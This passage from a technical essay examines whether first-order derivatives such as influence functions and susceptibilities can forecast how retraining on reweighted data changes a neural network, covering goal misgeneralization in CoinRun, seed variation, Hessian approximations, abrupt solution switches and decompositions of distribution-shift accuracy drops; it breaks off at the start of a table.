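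Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another test, they made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The behavior was consistent across training seeds. A developer who compared several trained agents would have found that they agreed, even on levels with a moved coin, because they had all learned the same wrong rule.

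Success rates can also make the problem hard to see, since an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points above the baseline.

No weighting of the original levels could have corrected the agents, because the two rules agree on every one of those levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. Reweighting can make a difference once the training set includes such levels. For example, giving each of them a weight of 25 and every other level a weight of about 0.51 would make them half of the weighted training data.

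The training data don't have to cover every situation the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it. Most of the test positions were still outside the support of P, but the training levels now included cases where the two rules disagree. This weakens the support argument, since the weights on those levels could affect what the agent does with a coin at the far left. But a few such cases aren't always enough. In a similar maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to find cheese placed in an area around one corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

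Nobody can yet calculate how many such cases an agent needs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses a one-dimensional version of CoinRun as an open problem. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play while the coin moves in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that the network ends up following "go right". For linear models, the answer depends on how the input is encoded, not on the random starting point. For two-layer networks of finite width, the problem was still open in September 2026 for every ε, including zero.

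### Seeds in language models

Language models trained from different seeds are similar in many ways. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was similar across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on artificial data before ordinary text. The effect of this extra stage on each category of downstream task had the same direction in all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

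Models trained with different random seeds agree less where data are scarce. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart such models' next-token probabilities were during training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones did not. Predictions for frequent tokens and function words converged faster and more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words.

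The largest differences appear when models must combine what they have learned. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each city by a code and gave no coordinates, so a model could learn the map only by piecing these statements together. All runs ended with training losses within 5% of each other.

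Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of this kind, the median accuracy was 89%. On questions that mixed cities from the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models these were, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

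In a separate experiment, the pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. The models learned two maps, with little information about how they fit together. Upweighting some of the existing statements couldn't have supplied the missing relation, and no fine-tuned model did well on questions that mixed the two regions. Even adding the missing statements after pretraining didn't help. When a model sees data can therefore matter as well as how heavily the data are weighted, and neither a density ratio nor a mixture path includes time.

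Real language models showed a milder version of the seed effect. Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. So Pythia runs that look very consistent during pretraining can still differ considerably in what they can learn to do afterwards.

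### From underspecification to internal structure

People who hold the first view accept most of this evidence. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see underspecification as the reason to study models' internal structure instead of relying on tests alone.

They also argue that a model may learn the wrong rule even when the data single out the right one. Take a simple solution that makes some mistakes and an accurate one that is more complex. In Bayesian learning with n examples, the log of the odds in favor of the simple solution is roughly

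n · (ℓ_accurate − ℓ_simple) + (λ_accurate − λ_simple) · log n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity and is smaller when more of the nearby parameter settings fit almost as well. The first term favors the accurate solution and grows faster with n, so the accurate solution eventually wins. Until then the simple one is more probable. If the gap in λ is 50 and the gap in loss is 0.01, this lasts until n reaches about 54,500.

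In CoinRun, the gap in loss between "go right" and "get the coin" comes entirely from levels where the coin has moved. If these levels are rare, the gap is small and the model keeps the simpler rule, "go right", for longer. Giving them more weight widens the gap and can make the model jump to "get the coin". A derivative taken at the simpler rule would not show this jump. This argument is about Bayesian learning, and Levine lists it as an open problem whether gradient descent selects between solutions in the same way.

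Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that steam engines also began as practical tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics for safety once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures. They also consider the objection that nobody can understand networks well enough. They answer that interpretability research has already found a lot of readable structure, but admit that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. The steam-engine comparison is a reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that responses to small reweightings will provide one.

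Yang and Park give better evidence that structure matters. They took two models that generalized badly and trained them to match the internal activity of a good model on ordinary pretraining text. When they then fine-tuned the two models while maintaining this match, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs on the same text left accuracy at about 7%, so the difference that mattered was inside the models and barely visible in their behavior on P.

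But Yang and Park couldn't reliably detect this difference in a model in advance. Simple summaries of the learned map barely correlated with later accuracy. Their best measure did much better than chance, but the tenth of models it ranked highest included only seven of the 15 good ones.

### Bringing in outside data

A defender of derivatives can grant that the training examples contain no information about some inputs, and use examples of those inputs from elsewhere. The mixture path can lead to any distribution Q, including one with inputs that the training distribution never produces. To compute a susceptibility toward Q, the researcher needs only the losses of the sampled parameter settings on examples from Q.

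This works in the example with v, where the covariance formula correctly forecast that v would rise from 0 toward 2. It also correctly forecasts a fall for a model that starts at v = 4. The two models respond identically to every reweighting of the training data, so distinguishing them requires examples from Q.

The observable can also be defined using data outside the training set. Wang and colleagues used losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers even when the wrong ones are longer or more heavily formatted. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change these losses.

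The local posterior partly answers the complaint that a derivative describes a single model, because it covers many nearby parameter settings. Wang and colleagues argue that the shape of the loss around a model reflects how the model computes its answers. Two models with the same loss can then have different averages over their nearby settings. However, the local posterior covers only a small region. With γ = 300, its standard deviation around v = 0 is 0.06, so v = 4 is almost 70 standard deviations away. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the local posterior confines attention to the basin that training found. The local posterior around one ResNet-50 gives no information about the other 49. This limitation matters to a developer who plans to retrain from a new seed, but not to one who will deploy that exact model.

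### Why not just test the model?

One objection to using outside data is that anyone who has examples from Q can run the model on them directly. The objection is correct if the question is how well the current model does on Q. With 400 labeled examples, a developer can measure accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, however far Q is from P, without a sampler or a linear approximation. A susceptibility toward Q also needs labeled examples, and it gives only a rate of change.

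But a test score doesn't show which training data caused the behavior. After one of Wang and colleagues' reweightings, the reward model got much worse at preferring a full answer over a refusal for safe questions. Accuracy on the easiest of these comparisons fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues used the weights to identify a likely cause, a small class of training pairs (2,112 of 74,508) in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. An ablation confirmed that these pairs largely accounted for the drop, and the team used this finding to choose a better target for the next reweighting.

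A test also can't show what retraining would change. A developer who finds a high loss on Q may want to know whether adding a little of Q to the training data would lower it, or whether upweighting existing examples would work as well. The derivative estimates both effects to first order from one set of samples. *Patterning* (2026) used susceptibilities to choose data weights that steer training toward one of two algorithms for a task with parentheses. These results are useful to someone who can retrain, but they don't forecast how the existing model will behave.

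Without examples from Q, nobody can test a model's behavior on Q or measure a susceptibility for it. The first view then depends on its boldest claim, that responses measured on training data reveal structure that also governs behavior elsewhere. Yang and Park's 278 models would be a good place to test this claim. A researcher could compute susceptibilities from the pretraining text alone and check whether they distinguish the 15 models that went on to generalize.

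## How far a first-order forecast reaches

A first-order forecast extends a tangent, so it is only sure to be accurate for very small changes in the data. The linear regime is the range of changes over which it stays accurate. The wider this regime is, the more useful the forecast is for a real shift.

A forecast may disagree with a retrained model because of curvature along the path, an error in the derivative, or chance variation in retraining. The derivative may be wrong because the network wasn't at a minimum, or because its Hessian was too large to handle exactly. Researchers have measured these errors mainly by deleting some training examples, retraining, and comparing the result with the forecast. Deleting a group sets its weight to zero, which moves the training distribution all the way from P to the distribution without that group.

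### Deleted groups and changing curvature

The influence function divides a gradient by the curvature of the full training loss. Once some examples are gone, the remaining loss is flatter and the parameters move further than forecast. For a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss,

actual change = forecast change / (1 − c)

where c is the deleted group's share of the total curvature. If the group supplies a fifth of the curvature, the actual change is 1.25 times the forecast. If it supplies half, the actual change is twice the forecast.

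Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this with regularized logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. From each of five datasets they deleted 1,700 different groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They chose groups that should break the approximation, such as clusters of similar examples. The rank correlation between forecast and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99. The forecasts were usually too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

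A forecast that uses the Hessian of the remaining data takes more computation, but it came close to the actual effects. The change in curvature therefore explains most of the error. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in naturally occurring groups, such as all the examples written by one crowdworker. They also constructed cases in which it fails, so the good ranking has been observed on real datasets but is not guaranteed. A ranking might be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several shifts would change the model most, but it is not enough to predict how many points of accuracy the model will lose.

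The underestimation gets worse when a model has many parameters relative to its number of examples. An example's leverage is its share of the curvature. Without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with 512 parameters and 40,000 examples has an average leverage of 1.3%, which hardly affects the forecast. With 1,000 examples, the average is 51%, and deleting a typical example moves the model about twice as far as forecast.

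Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the first-order forecast by dividing each example's influence by one minus its leverage before summing. This adds almost no computation for logistic regression. They deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the examples from five datasets of images, text and sound. The rescaled forecasts closely matched the refitted models in nearly every case, while the ordinary forecasts were typically too small. The two kinds of forecast agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or regularization was strong.

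However, the correction treats examples one at a time. Suppose a dataset contains 50 copies of one example, each with a leverage of 1%. Deleting them all removes half the curvature in the direction that matters, so the actual change is twice the ordinary forecast, but the rescaled forecast is only 1% larger than the ordinary one. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem excludes this case by assuming that different examples overlap little. In practice, their method did well on clusters of similar examples, which is encouraging because real shifts tend to reweight similar examples together.

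First-order forecasts do worst on sets of data points chosen for their influence. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) discusses a finding that rugged terrain holds back economic development in most of the world but not in Africa. That contrast may depend on two small island nations. For linear regression, the paper gives an exact formula for the effect of deleting any set, again using the curvature of the remaining data.

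An analyst can also test whether the largest effect is bigger than chance would produce. The analyst sets the suspicious examples aside, splits the rest into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. Comparing the original set's effect with the distribution of these maximum effects gives a p-value. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, very large effects are fairly common, so finding one may not indicate a problem. The test is also useful for forecasts, because a derivative that comes mostly from a handful of examples could be quite different in another sample from the same distribution.

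### Networks that have not reached a minimum

Logistic regression meets the assumptions behind the influence function, but deep networks usually don't. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement between forecasts and retrained networks to five sources. Retraining starts from random parameters and may end at a different minimum from the nearby one the derivative describes. Damping holds the forecast close to the current parameters. Developers often stop training early, so some of the change in a retrained network is progress that further training would have made without the reweighting. The last two sources are the linear approximation and the approximate solution of the equations for H⁻¹.

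Early stopping alone can reverse the sign of a comparison. Suppose training stopped when a parameter had reached 0.9 on its way to a minimum at 1, and deleting one example would move the minimum to 0.999. Training to the new minimum raises the parameter by 0.099, even though deleting the example lowers the minimum by 0.001.

In every model that Bae and colleagues studied, random restarts, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining. For most networks, the linear approximation and the equation solver each contributed at most a tenth as much. People usually use influence functions to predict the effect of retraining, but Bae and colleagues concluded that the functions accurately estimate a different quantity.

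That question concerns the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let w_s be the parameters at which training stopped. Instead of the training loss, the PBRF minimizes

average of D( f_w(x), f_{w_s}(x) ) + ε · ℓ(w) + (λ/2) · |w − w_s|²

The average runs over the training inputs. The Bregman divergence D measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones, and for squared error it is the squared difference. The middle term adds weight ε to one example's loss, and the last term penalizes changes to the parameters. When ε is zero, w_s is the minimizer by construction, even if training ended early. The influence function, computed with damping and a simplified Hessian, is the derivative of this minimizer with respect to ε.

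The forecast describes what happens when an example gains or loses weight while the model's other outputs stay roughly the same. This is closer to a short round of further training from the current parameters than to training a new network. The forecast can still help find mislabeled or influential examples. But a developer who plans to retrain from scratch on a different mix needs to know the full effect of retraining, and the PBRF excludes part of that effect by design.

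Later work has largely accepted the change of question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted it in 2023 while scaling up the method. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the original form as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its forecasts for groups of examples against the PBRF rather than against models trained on the reweighted data. This is a fair test of the approximation, but a good score isn't evidence that the forecasts would match the results of retraining.

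### Simplified Hessians

Computing even the PBRF's derivative for a large network requires further approximations. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each one worsens the forecasts, using handwritten-digit classifiers small enough to compute the exact Hessian. To score each method, they retrained on random halves of the data, about 5,000 times per setting, and computed the rank correlation between the forecasts and the actual results.

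The Hessian was simplified in four steps. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs themselves. The second drops interactions between layers. The third, EK-FAC, builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones and corrects its scale in each direction. The fourth, K-FAC, omits that correction. The table gives each step's share of the total error in the matrix and of the total drop in score.

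| Simplification | Matrix error, 10 epochs | Lost score, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Lost score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| No interactions between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Two small matrices per layer (EK-FAC) | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| No scale correction (K-FAC) | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

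(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The negative entry means the score improved slightly.)

A small error in the matrix can lower the score a lot. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step caused under 4% of the matrix error but almost three quarters of the lost score. After 1,000 epochs it had little effect on the score, and ignoring interactions between layers lowered it the most. The gaps between methods narrowed as training converged. In deeper networks, every method scored lower and interactions between layers grew stronger. The percentages won't carry over to a language model, because these networks had at most eight layers and the inputs were 64-pixel images. But ignoring interactions between layers is still a concern for language models, because EK-FAC, which researchers use on large ones, does this too.

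### Chance differences between runs

Even a perfect derivative can't forecast the chance differences between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

expected squared error = (forecast − average result)² + variance between runs

No forecasting method can reduce the second part. Even a forecast that exactly matched the average accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photographs would typically be off by about 2.4 points for a single new run.

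One response is to forecast the whole range of outcomes. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs depends on the dataset. They report that some training examples drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its average. For example, if half of all runs reach 20% accuracy on unfamiliar data and half reach 40%, a change in the data that brings every run to 30% leaves the average unchanged but removes the risk of a bad run.

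A new justification for influence functions comes from differentiating through the steps of training. Influence functions emerge as a limit of this procedure, and the argument doesn't need to start from a minimum or assume a convex loss.

It also matters whether a network's response to a disturbance is a stable property. Truong tested this in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026) on a small transformer learning addition modulo 97. Truong took 114 saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, from 20 training runs and continued training each one six times, three with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and three with it unchanged. Each continuation with tripled weight decay was paired with an unchanged one that saw the same batches, so the two differed only in weight decay. The response was the difference between the two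 in the logarithm of the test loss.

After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response to a change in weight decay, and chance differences between continuations accounted for the rest. The response in test loss typically varied by a factor of 2.3 between checkpoints but only 1.25 between continuations of the same checkpoint. The checkpoints' share of the variance fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000 because the effects of chance accumulated, so a response that is highly reproducible over a short horizon can be much less so over a longer one. Nobody has run the same test with a reweighting of the data.

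Truong also found that fifteen measurements of the network's weights, activity and gradients helped to predict how a checkpoint's response would differ from the average for its run. Using them to match checkpoints from different runs improved the matches by 16%, but 30% of the placebo tests, which scrambled the informative part of the measurements, did at least as well. This is a reason for caution about the first view, because a measurement that tracks a model's response during one run may not be comparable between separately trained models.

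### Exact derivatives of training

If chance and crude approximations cause most of the errors, removing both should make the forecasts much more accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed them by fixing every random element of training and computing the derivative exactly.

Training is a sequence of updates, each computed from the current parameters and the weighted gradients of one batch. The method starts with the derivative of the observable with respect to the final parameters and works backward through the updates. At each update, it calculates how changing the example weights there would affect the observable, then carries the derivative back to the previous update. Summing these contributions gives the exact derivative of the observable with respect to each training example's weight. The calculation doesn't use an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

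The researchers tested the forecasts by deleting random subsets of the data and retraining with the same random choices. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 1% of the examples missing, the rank correlation between forecast and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The new forecasts were also the right size, whereas the researchers had to rescale those from existing methods to plot them on the same graph.

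The forecast became less accurate as the share of training data deleted rose toward 20%. Since the derivative was exact and there was no randomness, only curvature along the path can explain the decline. This is the cleanest evidence available that deep networks have a linear regime of limited extent.

Deleting random training images hardly changes the distribution, so it doesn't show how far a first-order forecast reaches toward a different one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Deleting a random 1% of them typically moves the average of any feature by 0.00045 standard deviations. Deleting the 1% with the highest values of a bell-shaped feature moves its average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which is 60 times as much and looks far more like a real shift. Koh and colleagues avoided relying on random groups for this reason, but they worked with logistic regression. An obvious next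 step is to test forecasts from exact derivatives of a deep network on coherent groups like theirs.

Computing one derivative takes three to five times as long as training the model, and Ilyas and Engstrom need a separate one for each test example. But a developer who wants the average loss on Q can treat that average as a single observable and compute one derivative for all of Q, so computing time wouldn't rule out the forecast.

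A more serious condition is that training must be "smooth": a small change in the data weights must produce only a small change in the derivative. Doubling a small extra weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and for those a first-order forecast may be useless even for small reweightings. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to make the rest smooth. The resulting derivative leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

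### How far the parameters can move

In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) directly measured a linear regime in a current language model, Qwen3-4B. For each of 100 factual statements, they computed the gradient of the model's score for the correct answer with respect to the parameters in one part of a middle layer. They then moved those parameters a fixed distance along the gradient and compared the change in the score with the first-order forecast.

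| Size of step | Slope of the fitted line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A slope of 1 would mean that the changes were as large as the forecast predicted, and R² is the share of the variation in those changes that the line explains. The forecast was good up to a step of 0.01 and nearly worthless at 0.1.

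These steps are distances in parameter space, not changes in data weights. Converting between them requires knowing how far a reweighting moves the parameters, which Chang and colleagues didn't measure. Direction also matters, because they moved the parameters along a gradient, while a reweighting moves them furthest in directions where the training loss is flat. The test does show that the linear regime can end within a tenfold increase in step size, so a forecast that works for one reweighting may fail for another a few times larger.

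A forecast can also be accurate even when the change it predicts isn't sensible. Chang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the gradients for statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" were strongly aligned with those for their negations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85. The two gradients should point in opposite directions if a small step is to make the model more confident in a fact and less confident in its negation. Because they are aligned, a step within the linear regime that increases the model's confidence in a fact will often increase its confidence in the negation as well.

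### Examples the model already fits

Sometimes the derivative is correct but close to zero. In October 2026, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, proved that for squared error, logistic loss and some related losses,

response to an example's weight = response to its outcome × residual

The residual is the recorded outcome minus the model's prediction. If the outcome is 1 and the model predicts 0.99, doubling the example's weight has the same first-order effect as raising its outcome by 0.01. If the model fits the example exactly, a small change in its weight has no effect.

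Influence functions measure sensitivity to weights, so it is a mistake to use them to forecast what would happen if the outcomes themselves changed. The California Housing dataset records every house value above $500,000 as $500,001. Geertsema and Geertsema raised these capped values by 20% and refitted a small network. The response to outcomes predicted the resulting changes with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.24 for the influence function.

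If a flexible network fits every training example exactly, the first-order forecast is that no small reweighting of the data will change the network. The forecast is the same however much a conditional shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes.

The same experiments show that first-order forecasts can work well in good conditions. The networks had one hidden layer, training continued until the gradient was almost zero, and each refit started from the old parameters. With the exact Hessian, forecasts of the response to random changes in outcomes had an R² of at least 0.99 on three tabular datasets, one with a million examples. On handwritten digits the R² was 0.92, and replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix reduced it to 0.74.

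### Abrupt switches between solutions

Curvature usually spoils a forecast gradually. A model can also jump to a different solution, and a tangent gives no warning of this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula for the odds between two solutions, which explained why a simple rule can beat a more accurate one, can also show how a small change in the mix reverses the preference. Written for the simple solution, it is

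log odds = (complexity gap) · log n − n · (loss gap)

The complexity gap is how much larger λ is for the complex solution. The loss gap is how much higher the loss is for the simple one. Now let the data move along the mixture path. Suppose the complex solution is better by 0.01 under P, while the simple one is better by 0.09 under Q. As long as the two solutions themselves stay fixed, their losses change linearly with h, so the loss gap is 0.01 − 0.1h. With n = 20,000 and a complexity gap of 10,

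log odds = 10 × 9.90 − 20,000 × (0.01 − 0.1h) = −101 + 2,000h

| h | Log odds of the simple solution | Probability of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −101 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.040 | −21 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.048 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.050 | −1 | 28% |
| 0.052 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.060 | 19 | almost 100% |

The preference switches to the simple solution at about h = 0.05, and nearly all of the change happens within an interval of 0.003 in h. At h = 0, the derivative of the simple solution's probability is around 10⁻⁴¹, so the first-order forecast is that the simple solution will never appear. More precise measurement wouldn't help, and a susceptibility wouldn't reveal the switch either, because samples from the local posterior never include the simple solution. A mix with 10% new data, the share that *Structural Inference* used for its measurements, would be well past the switch.

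The switch point also depends on the amount of data. It is h = 0.008 with 10,000 examples and h = 0.074 with 40,000. More data widens the linear regime in this example because the complex solution's small advantage under P counts for more. The same model could therefore be safe from a given shift after one training run but not after a shorter one.

The calculation assumes that the complexity gap stays constant, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that λ depends on the data distribution. It also drops some smaller terms, but an error of 1 in the log odds would move the switch by only 0.0005. The bigger doubt is whether gradient descent follows Bayesian odds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and co-authors (2025) in which transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks.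 This matches the formula if more training acts like more data. But the switch came from further training, not a new data mix, and a network that starts from its old parameters might keep its old solution well past the point where the odds reverse.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experimental evidence that the mix itself can cause abrupt changes. The amount of knowledge models acquired changed suddenly both as the share of knowledge-rich data varied and as model size increased, and there were similar transitions in reasoning tasks.

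Limited capacity is enough to produce such a threshold. Suppose a model has a little spare capacity that it can use for either a set of rare facts or ordinary text. Using it for ordinary text lowers the average loss by 0.002. Learning the facts lowers the loss on each example about them by 1, so it lowers the average loss by the share of such examples in the mix. Below a share of 0.2%, using the capacity for ordinary text lowers the average loss more, and adding a few more examples of the facts changes nothing. Just above 0.2%, the model should learn all the facts. A developer who measured the response at 0.1% would wrongly conclude that these examples don't matter.

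Extrapolating from smaller models may predict thresholds like this one better than derivatives do. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* relates the threshold frequency to model size by a power law. If the relation holds widely, developers could find the threshold in several small models and extrapolate it to a large one.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet measured a deep network's linear regime along a path to a real target distribution with the other errors removed. A researcher could do this with existing tools by choosing several pairs of P and Q, such as data from two hospitals or two kinds of text, and computing the exact derivative of the loss on Q at h = 0. They would then retrain at many points from h = 0.01 to h = 1, first with the same random choices as the original run and then with new ones. With the random choices fixed, any gap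 between the forecast and the retrained model's loss would come from the shape of the path. The runs with new random choices would show how accurate the forecast remains when developers retrain as they normally do.

The comparison between forecast and actual changes should include the size and sign of each change. Rank correlation, the usual score, can be close to 1 even when every forecast is several times too small. Patterning experiments already retrain models using data weights chosen from first-order responses, but they are designed to produce a desired change and don't map where the forecasts fail.

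A second derivative could give an early warning of gradual failure. Half the ratio of the second derivative to the first, multiplied by h, approximates the relative error of the forecast. In the two-group example, this correctly predicts a 10% error at h = 0.025. If this also worked for deep networks, developers could estimate the width of the linear regime without retraining.

Neither derivative would detect a jump, because both describe the current solution. Finding jumps requires retraining at closely spaced values of h, since a jump like the one calculated above could easily fit between h = 0.04 and h = 0.06. It also requires models of several sizes, to check whether the jumps move predictably as size changes. If most pairs of distributions had no jumps, a derivative and a few retrained points might be enough to trace the whole path. If jumps were common, even an exact derivative would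 be a poor guide beyond the first jump.

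## How much of a real distribution shift is a reweighting

A forecast that uses only the training data needs the target distribution Q to be a reweighting of the training distribution P, with weights that can be calculated. This is true no matter how far along the mixture path a first-order forecast stays accurate. Unlabeled inputs from Q are enough to calculate the weights for a covariate shift within the support of P, but not for a conditional shift.

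### Dividing a drop in accuracy into three parts

Given some labeled data from Q, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues splits the change in a fixed model's loss into three parts. Write R_P(x) for the model's average loss on input x when outcomes follow P, and R_Q(x) for its average loss when they follow Q. The shared distribution S gives x a density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

and the three parts are:

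- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from shared inputs that become more frequent
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], from the changed relation between input and outcome
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from inputs that are rare or absent under P

Suppose one hospital trains a diagnostic model on patients under 80, and a second hospital, which also treats older patients, starts to use it.

| Age | Share under P | Share under Q | Share under S | Error under P | Error under Q |
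|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 50 to 79 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | — | 45% |

The overall error rate rises from 18% to 32%. To explain the rise, an analyst trains a classifier to tell which hospital a patient comes from, using equal numbers from each. For a patient under 50, the probability of coming from the second hospital is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or one third. It is one half for patients aged 50 to 79 and one for those over 80. The analyst weights each patient from the first hospital by this probability, and each patient from the second by one minus that probability. Both weighted groups are half under 50 and half aged 50 to 79.

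On these shared ages, the error rate is 20% with the first hospital's outcomes and 25% with the second's. The error rate therefore rises from 18% to 20%, then to 25%, then to 32%. The higher frequency of shared ages accounts for 2 points of the rise, the changed relation between age and outcome for 5, and the unshared ages for 7.

A developer who had only the first hospital's records and the ages of the second hospital's patients could do much less. Reweighting the two younger groups to the second hospital's proportions gives a forecast of 21.4%, which accounts for 3.4 of the 14 points. Reweighting could in principle also account for the 5 points from the changed relation. Misdiagnosed patients aged 50 to 79 would need a weight of 1.17, and correctly diagnosed patients under 50 would need 0.47. These weights are mild, but finding them requires outcomes from the second hospital. Reweighting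 cannot account for patients over 80, because the first hospital's records contain none.

The boundary between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. If S were proportional to the smaller of p and q, these parts would be 3.4 and 5.6 points instead of 2 and 7. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their qualitative conclusions didn't depend much on which shared distribution they chose.

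One of their census examples shows how decomposing a drop can guide a repair. They created the nine-point drop between West Virginia and Maryland by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with otherwise identical records had different chances of holding a job in the two states. The decomposition attributed a substantial part of the drop to conditional shift. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

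Whether a shift is conditional therefore depends on which columns the dataset contains. An analyst could imitate much of the difference by giving more weight to educated West Virginians, but only if the dataset records education. Otherwise the analyst can't tell which people to upweight, even though they are in the data.

In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Most of the drop in accuracy fell in the third part of the decomposition. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. They then built a training set in which young people were overrepresented but older people still appeared. The first part was larger this time, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting can therefore work for the right kind of shift, although the researchers designed this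 shift to be of that kind.

Making the inputs look alike doesn't always help. Cai and colleagues also examined a neural network that learns features that make satellite images from P hard to tell apart from those from Q. Compared with a network trained in the ordinary way, it lost less accuracy to changes in the features but more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and its accuracy on Q was no better.

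### Natural shifts in tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the decomposition to five tabular datasets to find out which kinds of shift occur naturally. Three of the datasets come from a US census survey and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The paper's benchmark, WhyShift, tests 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. It later grew into the 45-method comparison in which DRO did no better than ordinary training.

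They considered 169 pairs of P and Q, mostly different states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). In 70.2%, it accounted for more than 60%. Seven settings, which the researchers chose to cover a range of shifts, show how much the mixture varies:

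| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share from conditional shift | R² between accuracy on P and on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
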